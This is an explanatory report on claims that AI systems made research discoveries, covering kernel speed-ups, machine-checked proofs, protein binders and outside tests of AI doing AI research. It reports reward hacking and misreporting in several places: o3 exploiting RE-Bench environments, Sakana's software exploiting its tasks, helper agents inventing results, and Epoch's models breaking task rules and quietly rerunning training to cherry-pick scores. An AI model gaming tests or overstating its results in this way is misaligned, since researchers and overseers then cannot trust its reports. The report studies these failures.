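On 19 November 2025, nine months after Sakana's apology, Intology (2025), the developer of Zochi, announced Locus as "the first AI system to outperform human experts at AI R&D". It said that Locus conducts research autonomously over several days. It claimed that Locus achieved "superhuman results" on RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks, with the same resources as the human experts. It also claimed that Locus had sped up kernels by as much as 100 times.

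No outsider appears to have re-timed the kernels. Intology's announcement on X did not include the operation behind the largest speed-up or the typical result. The maximum speed-up can be far larger than the median, as it was in Sakana's figures even before anyone found a fault in them. A check would start by testing the kernel with the largest speed-up on new inputs and comparing its time with the fastest the hardware allows. Locus may well pass, since Intology had months to learn from Sakana's mistake and some operations leave room for very large gains.

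Comparing Locus with human experts raises a different difficulty, because each human attempt METR collected for RE-Bench lasted eight hours, whereas Intology emphasises that Locus improves over much longer runs. The comparison therefore requires an estimate of what people would achieve in several days. One way to estimate this is to take the best of several eight-hour attempts by different people. This could underestimate human performance, because each person starts from scratch, while one person working for several days could build on the first day's results. Intology does not explain in its posts on X how it made the comparison.

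Checking RE-Bench scores also requires reading the winning code. The forum post *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* recounts METR's finding that some models, especially OpenAI's o3, often scored well by exploiting the test environment instead of doing the intended work. According to the post, the easiest task to exploit was making a training script run faster while preserving the resulting model. Sakana's software went wrong on much the same kind of task. There is no evidence that Locus exploited anything, but a high score alone cannot rule it out.

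At least one forum commenter doubted that a scaffold could improve existing models so much, and complained that Intology had published no paper. These objections are reasons to run a test, but they are not test results. Intology does not appear to have published a reply or a correction, and both claims remain untested.

### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind a large collection of problems, many of them very hard. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists them and marks each as open or solved. In October 2025, people using OpenAI's GPT-5 reported on X that the model had resolved some of the open problems.

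eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces the claim about Erdős problems to an accurate post about problem 339, which GPT-5 had settled "by realizing it had been solved 20 years ago". The mathematician Mark Sellke then posted that the model had identified ten problems that were "listed as open", referring to their status on a website. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, restated this as "solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and added that they had "all been open for decades".

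Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". Anthony Ha (2025) reports in *OpenAI's 'embarrassing' math* that the site marks a problem "open" when Bloom is "unaware of a paper which solves it". GPT-5 had found papers that contained solutions. A-Lab's developers had run into a similar problem with a database that marked known materials as "theoretical". In both cases, the label described what one catalogue contained, but readers took it to describe everything that was known.

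Weil quickly deleted his post, and Ha was describing it as deleted by 19 October. According to Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend only to be smacked down*, Weil acknowledged that he had misunderstood Sellke's post. The Decoder reports that most of the original posts disappeared and that the researchers admitted their mistake. Demis Hassabis, head of rival Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing".

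OpenAI's claim to have solved ten open problems was withdrawn. Bloom did confirm the more modest claim that GPT-5 had found published solutions he did not know about. This is useful because a mathematician who trusted the list could have spent months on a problem already solved, and a keyword search can miss an old paper that states the problem in different words. The ten successes do not show how reliable the search was, since that also depends on how many solutions it missed and how many irrelevant papers people had to discard. It is also unclear from Bloom's reply how much the reported progress on eleven other problems amounted to.

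Humans had already found the results that Weil described in 2025. AI systems did solve problems in 2026 that were still open, but those proofs don't support what he wrote.

### What each correction leaves behind

Sakana corrected different copies of its claim in different ways. The table compares these corrections with OpenAI's deletion, Intology's silence and the formal correction that A-Lab's developers published in *Nature*.

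| What the developer did | Where | What a later reader finds |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted the claim | Weil's post about GPT-5 | No post, though the press has quoted it |
| Added a note | Sakana's first paper | An admission on page 22, but speed-ups of 50 times or more still in the abstract |
| Replaced the page | Sakana's launch announcement | The abstract of the new paper, with no mention of the old claim |
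| Left the page unchanged | Sakana's project page, as stored in November 2025 | Speed-ups of 381 and 147 times, with no warning |
| Published a formal correction | A-Lab's paper | The revised count of materials and the reasons for it |
| Made no correction | Intology's posts about Locus | The original claims |

Weil's deletion was the fastest remedy, and it stopped people from sharing the false statement from its source. But readers can't learn from a deleted post what was wrong with it, and those who had already seen it would have learned of the mistake only from Bloom, Weil's acknowledgement or the press.

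By contrast, Sakana's added note has the advantage of keeping the claim and the admission in one document, but it is easy to miss. Someone who reads only the abstract will still see the large speed-ups. The note is also milder than the company's statement on X, where Sakana wrote "a number of cases" instead of "a small percentage of cases" and acknowledged that the software could also exploit the tasks in other ways.

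The new paper is the most useful part of Sakana AI's response, since it shows how the loopholes work and offers a better test. But the company replaced the original announcement with the paper's abstract, at the same web address, without explaining the change. Anyone who follows an old link to check the claim of 10- to 100-fold speed-ups will find an abstract about robust testing and no sign that the company ever made the claim. Nine months after the apology, the separate project page still advertised a 381-fold speed-up.

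With the first paper, Sakana also released an archive of about 30,000 kernels, which it called "verified" and recommended for training other models. When the outside team downloaded the archive in March 2026, it still included kernels labeled correct that the team's review rejected for skipping the intended work. A model trained on those kernels could learn the same shortcuts.

A-Lab's correction avoids most of these problems because it is part of the scientific record and explains which results changed and why. But it appeared more than two years after the original paper, while Sakana and Weil admitted their mistakes within days. A developer could do both by immediately adding a short warning to every copy of the claim and publishing a full account later.

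Intology has left its announcement unchanged, which could mean that it has nothing to correct or that nobody has found its mistake. The false claims by Sakana and Weil were unusually easy to expose, since Sakana had published its kernels and Bloom knew what "open" meant on his own website. Outsiders would need Locus's solutions to the RE-Bench tasks and the calculation behind the human score to test the claim about human experts in the same way.

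## Which announced discoveries held up?

Outsiders exposed Sakana's false speed-ups within days because the company had published its kernels. In the autumn of 2026, they confirmed several larger claims about as quickly because the developers had again published work that anyone could check. Anthropic and OpenAI had published mathematical proofs that can be checked by computer, and Anthropic had given a testable explanation of the origin of some suspicious cryptographic numbers. Anthropic's claim to have designed new proteins was harder to check because that requires a laboratory.

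### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The hypothesis (ETH) is about a puzzle called 3-SAT, which has *n* on-off switches and a list of conditions. Each condition involves three switches, for example "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 7 is on". The task is to find out whether any combination of switch positions meets every condition. There are 2ⁿ combinations, so each extra switch doubles the work of a program that tries them all. Faster programs need only about 2ᶜⁿ steps, where *c* is a fixed number below 1. If *c* is 0.4, ten extra switches multiply the work by 16 instead of 1,024.

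In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a limit to such improvements, now called the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). It states that, for some *c* greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT with *n* variables needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps. Nobody had proved it, but researchers used it to argue that many other problems are hard. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic counted more than 800 papers that assume ETH or a stronger hypothesis.

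The hypothesis is false. OpenAI published a proof on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic followed with its own. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, explains the result. The exponent in OpenAI's algorithm is roughly *n* × (log log *n*)/√(log *n*) instead of *c* × *n*. The fraction that multiplies *n* shrinks towards zero as the puzzle grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed *c*.

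The fraction shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, and ignoring a constant factor, it is still about 0.66 for a puzzle with 2¹⁰⁰ switches. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm tries every setting on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer can store. The refutation therefore changes theory but has no effect on software. Fortnow also points out that the algorithm gives nothing new for some other famous hard problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities. Results that assumed ETH have lost their support but may still be true.

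### How outsiders confirmed the refutation

Both companies released their proofs in Lean, so anyone can download and check them without trusting either company. OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly slower algorithm than the one in its paper, but the slower algorithm also refutes ETH.

People then reworked the argument in their own words. By 28 October, two days after the release, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an "elementary and self-contained" 18-page proof, as Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Mazor and Pass used ChatGPT extensively but say the main ideas were their own.

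These new proofs test whether the companies' formal theorems state the intended problem, which Lean cannot check. A person who sets out to prove ETH false starts from the textbook definition. If the formal theorems had been about a subtly different problem, people who tried to rewrite the argument would probably have got stuck.

Novaknown reported on 28 November that no person had confirmed either company's proof. OpenAI had recruited three unpaid specialists to examine its paper: Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT. In *Message to the TCS Community on ETH*, they warned colleagues that their names might appear in connection with the release, and they later asked readers not to treat their involvement as certification. They had not yet issued a report. But the refutation held up, and it no longer depends on the companies' own papers, since Lean has verified the steps and other researchers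 have published shorter proofs of the same result.

Number theorists have also reworked another of OpenAI's proofs. Landau-Siegel zeros are hypothetical points at which certain functions used to study prime numbers would equal zero, and their existence would have contradicted much of what mathematicians expect about the primes. In early October, OpenAI published a proof that there are none. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes what followed as a competition to find the shortest proof. Ben Green of Oxford obtained an elegant version through conversations with OpenAI's Astra model, and Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, shortened the proof to three pages. A proof written with help from the original developer's model is less independent than one written from scratch, but a three-page proof that uses mostly classical methods is short enough for many specialists to check by hand.

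In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the claim that P ≠ NP. (P = NP would mean that whenever a computer can quickly check a solution, it can also quickly find one.) Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) adds that OpenAI has settled how fast arithmetic procedures can multiply large matrices. In October, OpenAI found a method that takes about *n*^2.25 steps for matrices with *n* rows and columns, and in November it proved that the exponent cannot be lower. Gasarch had thought that 2.25 might be the best possible exponent, but had never considered that anyone would prove it.

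### What a machine-checked proof leaves open

Ziad Ramadan's claimed proof that P = NP did not hold up, although the Lean files published with it are valid. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the files, examined 2,757 declarations and found no gaps or unusual assumptions (*GCY's audit of the claimed degree-4 P = NP proof (UACD)*, 2026). But the theorems do not imply that P = NP. Ramadan's method combines clues in groups of up to four, and the theorems guarantee an answer to every puzzle only if the groups can be as large as the puzzle requires. When the auditors ran the program on small puzzles with no solution, it returned "UNDECIDED".

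Somebody therefore has to read the formal statement, even when nobody needs to read the proof. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. The hypothesis is about where the zeta function, which encodes the pattern of the primes, equals zero. The formal statement is only about twenty lines long, and Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through it clause by clause. The statement also covers a family of related functions. Some of these have zeros that mathematicians do not count for this purpose, and the statement excludes them by requiring a number to be greater than zero instead of at least zero. A clause that excluded too many zeros would have made the theorem weaker than the real hypothesis.

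Outsiders have done most of this reading for ETH. Szeider judged that OpenAI's formal statement correctly expresses the intended result, with the slower running time. Anthropic left the comparison of its Lean and printed proofs to AI models, according to Novaknown, and other copies of the models that wrote the Lean proof reviewed it. Totó Busnello, a volunteer, has since read both companies' statements but did not compare them with the papers.

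The Lean proofs also count steps on an idealised machine, while the papers give times for an ordinary computer. Carlos Toledo, another volunteer, reported on 6 November that he had closed this gap with the help of Claude agents. He said that whether the formal definition of ETH matches the textbook one is still a matter of interpretation and has not been proved.

Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show who wrote it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm "with 14M output tokens and no human input", and that the company's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. This account is more precise than Intology's account of Zochi's work because it separates the discovery from the writing. It does not cover who chose the problem or how many others the model had failed to solve. The claim of no human input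 is untested, and an outsider would need the model's transcripts to test it.

Credit is harder still to settle. Green wrote of his own short proof that "no human originality is claimed", but few authors have a career reason to disclaim credit. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, notes that theoretical computer scientists list authors alphabetically, so readers could not tell who had done what even before AI. Many papers now include a statement about how the authors used AI. Fortnow expects people to write these statements carefully, and perhaps misleadingly, once committees use them to judge candidates. Companies' statements about their own models have the same weakness. Fortnow recommends guidelines from a group of theory faculty, who want hiring committees to look at only a few recent works and test how well each candidate understands them, though such a test would not show who found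 a proof.

### Complaints about OpenAI's announcements

Many mathematicians accept the proofs but object to how OpenAI has released them. When the company published ten AI-generated results at the start of August, critics accused it of research misconduct (Howlett, *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*). In September, rumours spread about the origins of another proof, on the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI denied all the allegations (Howlett, *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*).

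The largest release came on 6 October. In *Open No More*, Fortnow (2026) counted 722 manuscripts that solve 372 major open problems, and reported that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems it received. That implies it received more than 3,700 problems. Sakana and Intology gave no success rate when they announced their accepted papers. The 372 solutions are still remarkable, but the rate shows that AI cannot yet solve every problem.

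Mathematicians complained that the papers were badly written. Fortnow offers a partial defence in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), writing that early versions of human proofs are often messy too and that a reader who gets stuck can now ask an AI for help. But OpenAI released hundreds of messy proofs overnight, while a human author usually produces one at a time, and people who had not agreed to read them were left to do so. Even for ETH, where OpenAI involved outside experts before publication, the first version was "completely unreadable" and a team needed ten days to rewrite it, according to an article in *Science* that Novaknown cites.

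The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the October release and wrote that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, dismisses that argument because mathematicians have never needed a request to prove a theorem, but he wants his field to press AI companies to behave better. He also thinks people will find new uses for the results once they understand the ideas behind them, so it matters how readable the papers are.

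OpenAI changed its approach for the ETH release. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described OpenAI's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and said the company had asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. "Raw data" is a fair description of a correct proof that few people understand, though it is much more modest than most launch claims. The criticism continued, and in November the Hindustan Times carried an article headlined "OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up".

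None of these complaints shows that a proof is wrong. The dispute over the 2026 proofs is about credit, readability and who checks them, unlike the 2025 dispute over OpenAI's ten Erdős problems.

### Where the elliptic-curve seeds came from

Computers use mathematical objects called elliptic curves to sign messages and set up secure connections. An American standard adopted in 2000 specifies particular curves, which its designers generated from starting numbers called seeds. The National Security Agency supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from. Some cryptographers suspected that the agency had tried many seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness that only it knew about.

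On 16 October 2026, in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, Anthropic announced that an internal Claude model had found where the curves' seeds came from in under half an hour. They came from an ordinary random number generator that took its starting value from a computer's clock. People had been searching for a joke phrase because an agency employee remembered that the seeds came from one.

Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result and reported it in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*. He had good reason to be careful, because a correct answer would claim the bounty. The right generator and starting time are hard to find, but the check is unusually decisive because anyone can run a proposed pair and compare the output with the published seeds.

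The claim about the seeds' origin held up. Each seed is 160 bits long, so a wrong explanation would have a 1 in 2¹⁶⁰ chance of matching one on each try. Even if Claude had tested a trillion starting values, the chance of an accidental match would have been about 1 in 2¹²⁰. The finding makes a backdoor much less plausible, because an agency that had searched for a weak curve would be unlikely to have ended up with the output of a generator started from a clock. Anthropic is the only source for how long the search took and how much people contributed.

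### Protein binders for 14 of 15 targets

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had designed binders, which are proteins that attach to a particular target protein, for 14 of 15 targets. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made the proteins and measured whether they bound. Many medicines work by binding to a target, so designing a binder is an early step in developing some drugs.

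Claude ran specialised protein-design programs that were already public. It chose where on each target the designs should attach, generated candidates and selected up to 30 designs per target in each of several runs. People wrote a prompt of roughly 30,000 tokens, approved access requests, kept the computers running and ordered the laboratory tests. A run covering all the targets could use up to 12,500 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which would cost about $25,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

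In total, 354 of the 1,320 designs (27%) bound to their targets. The rate for individual targets ranged from 0% to 90%. None of the 90 designs for maltose-binding protein, which has a smooth surface with little to hold on to, was confirmed to bind. Anthropic excluded a sixteenth target because the protein clumped and stuck to other things, which made the measurements inconclusive.

The hit rates are more informative than the headline figure of 14 out of 15, because a target counted as a success if at least one design bound to it. At a typical hit rate of 10%, 30 attempts would produce at least one binder 96% of the time if every target were equally difficult. Some targets are much harder than others, so a conventional campaign would probably miss more than 4% of them. The best comparison is for RBX1, a protein that had been the subject of an open competition. One of Anthropic's models had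 a hit rate of 40% on it, compared with 3.7% for the competition's entrants, and the model's top-ranked design bound more tightly than the winning entry.

Using an outside laboratory for the measurements removes the serious risk that a developer will misread its own experiment in its own favour. Adaptyv and Twist have reputations to protect and no obvious reason to invent results. But a contractor tests only what its customer sends, and Anthropic chose the targets, decided what to publish and compared the results with past campaigns. If a quirk of the measurement makes a protein appear to bind, the contractor may also record the same false result every time. Anthropic plans further tests to confirm the hit rates and binding strength.

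To replicate the results independently, another group would choose new targets, run Claude on them and measure the proteins by a different method. That would show whether the hit rates hold for targets Anthropic did not choose. Anthropic has published its prompts, designs and data, so any suitable laboratory can already make the same proteins and measure them again. Repeating the design work is harder, because Anthropic restricts the use of its most capable models for biology.

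The claim has not been independently tested, since Anthropic arranged the only published measurements. The evidence for it is much stronger than for most untested claims, but it only concerns binding. Anthropic acknowledges that small binders of this kind are not a standard type of drug, and that even one that binds tightly is only a first step towards a medicine.

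## Do outside tests bear out the claim that AI can now do AI research?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models were speeding up the development of new models. Outsiders cannot see the work behind these claims, though anyone can run a proof checker on the mathematics the companies publish. Two outside groups studied a related question by giving the companies' models whole research projects in machine learning and comparing the results with human work.

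The claims matter because a model that could do all of AI research could design its own successor, which Anthropic calls recursive self-improvement. Neither company claims to have reached that point.

### What the companies said

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that the model Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

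Anthropic also gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster. The goal and the measure are fixed in advance, and Anthropic concedes that large gaps remain when Claude has to choose its own goals.

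It tried to measure part of that judgement with 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour. Mythos Preview was given only the work before the detour and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, acting as judge, was also given the outcome of the session and rated the model's proposal better than the human's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the human's next step was already strong, the judge rated the models' proposals better only about 20% of the time. The test shows that a model can often improve on a researcher's mistakes, provided someone can identify the mistakes.

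OpenAI called GPT-5.6 its "strongest model yet for accelerating AI research" when it released the family of models in July. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the flagship, Sol, scored 57.9% on the company's own tests of self-improvement skills, compared with 41.7% for the previous model. According to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI also said at the launch event that Sol had helped to post-train Luna, the smallest model in the family, and had saved researchers several weeks. (In post-training, developers teach a model that has already learned from a large body of text to follow instructions and solve problems.) OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the 81-page safety report published with the models, does not mention Sol's work on Luna, but it does state that none of the three models reaches the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

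In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August the company's research staff were running 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of their own. OpenAI plans to have a full "automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

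Agent time measures how much agents are used, so eight hours spent on a useless experiment add as much to the total as eight hours spent on a good one. OpenAI acknowledges that research as a whole probably won't speed up by as much as such figures increase. Its agents also still needed a lot of steering. In more than half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had intervened at least once. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

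Almost all of these statements describe AI helping with research that people direct. No outsider appears to have published a check of the figures, so it is untested whether AI is speeding up the companies' research and whether OpenAI has built a research intern. Both claims are plausible, and both companies were open about the weaknesses of their measurements.

### The automated weak-to-strong researcher

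In April 2026 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic describes as "the first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project end to end". Several Claude agents worked in parallel on the AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. They proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings.

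The score for such work is the share of a gap that a method recovers. The gap is the difference between how well the weak supervisor does by itself and how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% of it in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. If the weak supervisor scored 60% and the strong model trained on correct answers scored 80%, the humans' method would bring the strong model to 64.6% and the agents' method would bring it to 79.4%.

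This is a large difference, although the agents had about ten times as many working hours as two people have in a week. Anthropic says that the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size it sells, and that people chose the problem and the scoring method. In their survey of earlier tests, Kirgis and colleagues therefore class the project with tasks that a program can grade. The agents did not need to decide what would count as an answer, because they could see from the score how close they were.

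No one outside Anthropic appears to have repeated the experiment, so the claim is untested. Anthropic's evidence supports the narrower claim that agents can design all the experiments for a research problem once people have chosen the problem and a way to score progress on it.

### Shadow evaluations of two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues studied what happens when there is no such score. In the summer of 2026 they ran shadow evaluations on two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, with the papers' authors as graders. One task was to find out whether a chatbot's personality can be broken down into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's internal weights. The other was to create a detector that warns users when changes in the data are making a model that predicts from tables of data less accurate.

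The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 in model credits, a separate budget for graphics chips, and full access to a computer and the web. The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets. They then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any conference submission.

| Criterion | Personality traits | Accuracy detector |
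|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents did all the engineering themselves. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, and repaired four rented machines that kept crashing. Before the tests, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that an agent would get stuck in errors it could not fix, but none did. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, deal with practical matters such as passwords, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable draft. The papers' authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and much like their own early ideas.

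Kirgis and colleagues used the logs to identify five faults in the research that followed: poor judgement of what makes a result publishable, uncreative responses to problems with the research design, failure to abandon dead ends, poor use of time and money, and increasing neglect of instructions.

The detector project shows several of them at once. The agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within the first fourteen hours, based on small tests. It had about 110 hours left but never tried a fundamentally different approach. Instead it wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the requested kind could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, since the failure of a few methods is little evidence that all others would fail.

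The personality agent planned to spend 42 hours comparing three methods but settled on the first after five hours because early results looked positive.

Both agents had to get reviews from other AI systems as they worked. In about fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewing program never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and claiming less. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, found it "dense and heavily hedged". Both agents finished with more than half of their model credits unspent. Both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, and NeurIPS would have rejected them without review for that alone.

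But the agents reported their results honestly. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a helper agent invented or misreported something. The main agent, which was instructed to check the helpers' work, caught all five.

### Objections and replies

Two papers are too small a sample to establish how often agents fail. Before the tests, the median estimate among the team's collaborators was a 30% chance that an agent would earn at least a weak accept. At that rate, both papers would be rejected 49% of the time. The logs are more informative, because the same faults appeared in both projects and in two earlier trial runs.

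The graders also knew that a machine had written the papers, and each had already answered the same question in their own way. Africa's review gives some reason to worry that this biased them. In a side comment that he said he would leave out of a real review, he wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". A reviewer who had not written a paper on the question might not have minded. But the reviews object to problems such as hand-picked data and conclusions that do not follow, which have little to do with a preferred method. Kirgis and colleagues have published the reviews, and the full working files for one of the projects, so that other experts can judge for themselves.

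Another complaint is that the scaffold, the software around the model, was weak. Cong Lu, who co-created Sakana's AI Scientist and now works at the start-up Recursive Superintelligence, told *Nature* that the agents had too few guardrails. *AI isn't ready to research itself*, the magazine's news story on the study, reports that he thinks a more restrictive scaffold like Sakana's would easily have solved some of the problems. That is probably true of the page limit and the unspent budget, but it is less clear how a scaffold would supply a better idea after the first six had failed.

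The team had already tried to answer this objection by repeating the detector project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's own agent software. Sol used a real dataset in which conditions had changed, whereas the Claude agent had relied mostly on artificial changes. Otherwise, Kirgis and colleagues report nearly the same faults. Sol mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending the $3,000 in just over two days and leaving no money for the remaining time of almost 100 hours. The team also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the original scaffold after the trial runs, with little success. One repeat cannot rule out that a better scaffold would help, and eleven of the twelve collaborators had said beforehand that it would or might.

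The sceptics' expectations may also have influenced the study. Sayash Kapoor co-wrote the book *AI Snake Oil*, and Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They recruited collaborators with other views. Some of these collaborators still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or just reasoned badly, though nobody on the team argues that either paper was good.

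### InnovationEval: rediscovering a training method

The research group Epoch AI avoided the problem of biased graders by using a numerical score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test in which a model has to invent a new post-training technique. Epoch compares the technique with one from a recent paper by human researchers that the model has never seen.

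The human technique is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each a strong existing method to start from and 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time, but no internet access. At $2 an hour, the chip time would cost about $6,000 per model.

By a generous measure, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But it made training much slower, and part of its gain came from breaking the task's rules. When Epoch compared scores after similar training times and counted only the gain made within the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even that small gain seems to have come from methods already available to Sol. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement.

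Both models nevertheless submitted write-ups that implied success. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best results. Scores vary by chance between runs, so this makes a useless method look good. If a method's true score is 50 and repeated runs typically land within about a point of that (a standard deviation of 1), the best of ten runs will score about 51.5 on average. A report that gives only the best run will then show a 1.5-point improvement that does not exist. Fable 5 described its repeats in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them.

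This differs from the honest reporting in the shadow evaluations. One likely reason is that InnovationEval gave the models a number to raise, while the shadow evaluations did not. Kirgis and colleagues had also told their main agent to check its helpers' work. Epoch's finding makes the models less useful as researchers, because a person has to check every result before using it.

Epoch also tested two of the newer models that came out before it finished its report. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, so these runs tested whether the models could carry out a known idea.

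| Model | Had it seen the SDPO paper? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 15% of SDPO's gain after adjustments |
| Claude Fable 5 | No | No gain |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably, in training | The highest score, but below SDPO's |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Probably, in training | Tried SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments |
| Claude Fable 5, second test | Yes, Epoch supplied the text | Below SDPO's score |

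Astra based its method on a partial reconstruction of SDPO and did not credit the paper, although it had searched the starting code for the name SDPO. Owen and Bye conclude that these models still have difficulty both coming up with ideas and executing them.

InnovationEval has covered only one technique so far, and SDPO is a demanding standard because it is a published success. Many human attempts to improve post-training presumably fail and never become papers, and a typical research team with 3,000 chip-hours might not have matched SDPO either. The test therefore shows that the models fell well short of one good human result, but not how they compare with an average researcher.

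### Do the tests contradict the companies?

Outside tests mostly don't measure what developers have claimed. OpenAI's research intern carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. The agents in the shadow evaluations did many such tasks well without human direction, which fits OpenAI's account better than the view that the models are useless for research.

The difference is clearest in post-training, where OpenAI and Epoch both reported on the same model, Sol. OpenAI said that Sol had helped its researchers post-train Luna. Epoch asked Sol to invent a better post-training method. Helping to post-train a model can mostly involve preparing data, starting runs, watching for faults and adjusting settings, using methods that people already understand. A model could save researchers weeks on that work without coming up with a useful new method.

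Anthropic's use of the term "open-ended" is harder to reconcile with the shadow evaluations. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of its staff's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, as judged by another copy of Claude. In one example, a software upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the single setting responsible in about two hours, work that Anthropic says would normally take two to three days. The task was open-ended in that nobody had told Claude where to look, but it was obvious when the problem was solved because the crashes stopped. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to judge for themselves whether they had answered the question, and they did so poorly.

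How much this matters depends on where progress in AI comes from. Anthropic argues that brilliant new ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, agents can greatly speed up AI development even if they never write a good conference paper. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much of the work at leading companies depends on the kind of open-ended research they tested.

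The essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which accompanies their study, argues the other side using Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. In a 100-day project, people might spend 80 days on coding and experiments and 20 on choosing questions and judging results. If AI does the coding and experiments a hundred times faster, the project takes 20.8 days, which is only 4.8 times as fast. If choosing questions and judging results takes 50 of the 100 days, the project is about twice as fast. Anthropic accepts the principle and reports that checking code has already become a bottleneck for its staff.

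InnovationEval is harder for the companies to dismiss than the shadow evaluations, because SDPO is the kind of modest improvement that Anthropic says drives most progress and the models had a clear score to aim at. The models still fell far short, which does not refute what the companies wrote about speeding up human work but is good evidence against the broader reading that their summer 2026 models could take over the research.

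Kirgis and colleagues left Fable 5 out of their main tests because Anthropic has deliberately limited what it can do in advanced AI research. If those limits were active in Epoch's runs, Fable 5's failure there is weak evidence about the versions that Anthropic's own researchers use.

### Newer models

One result with a newer model points the other way. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments and interpret the results when someone else has chosen the problem. The same separate program wrote the code for every model, so that programming skill would not affect the outcome. At least two human experts attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best of their attempts was the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the experts overall. The experts needed 2.3 times as much computing to reach the same score (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37), and the model's runs cost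 about a thirtieth of the experts' average.

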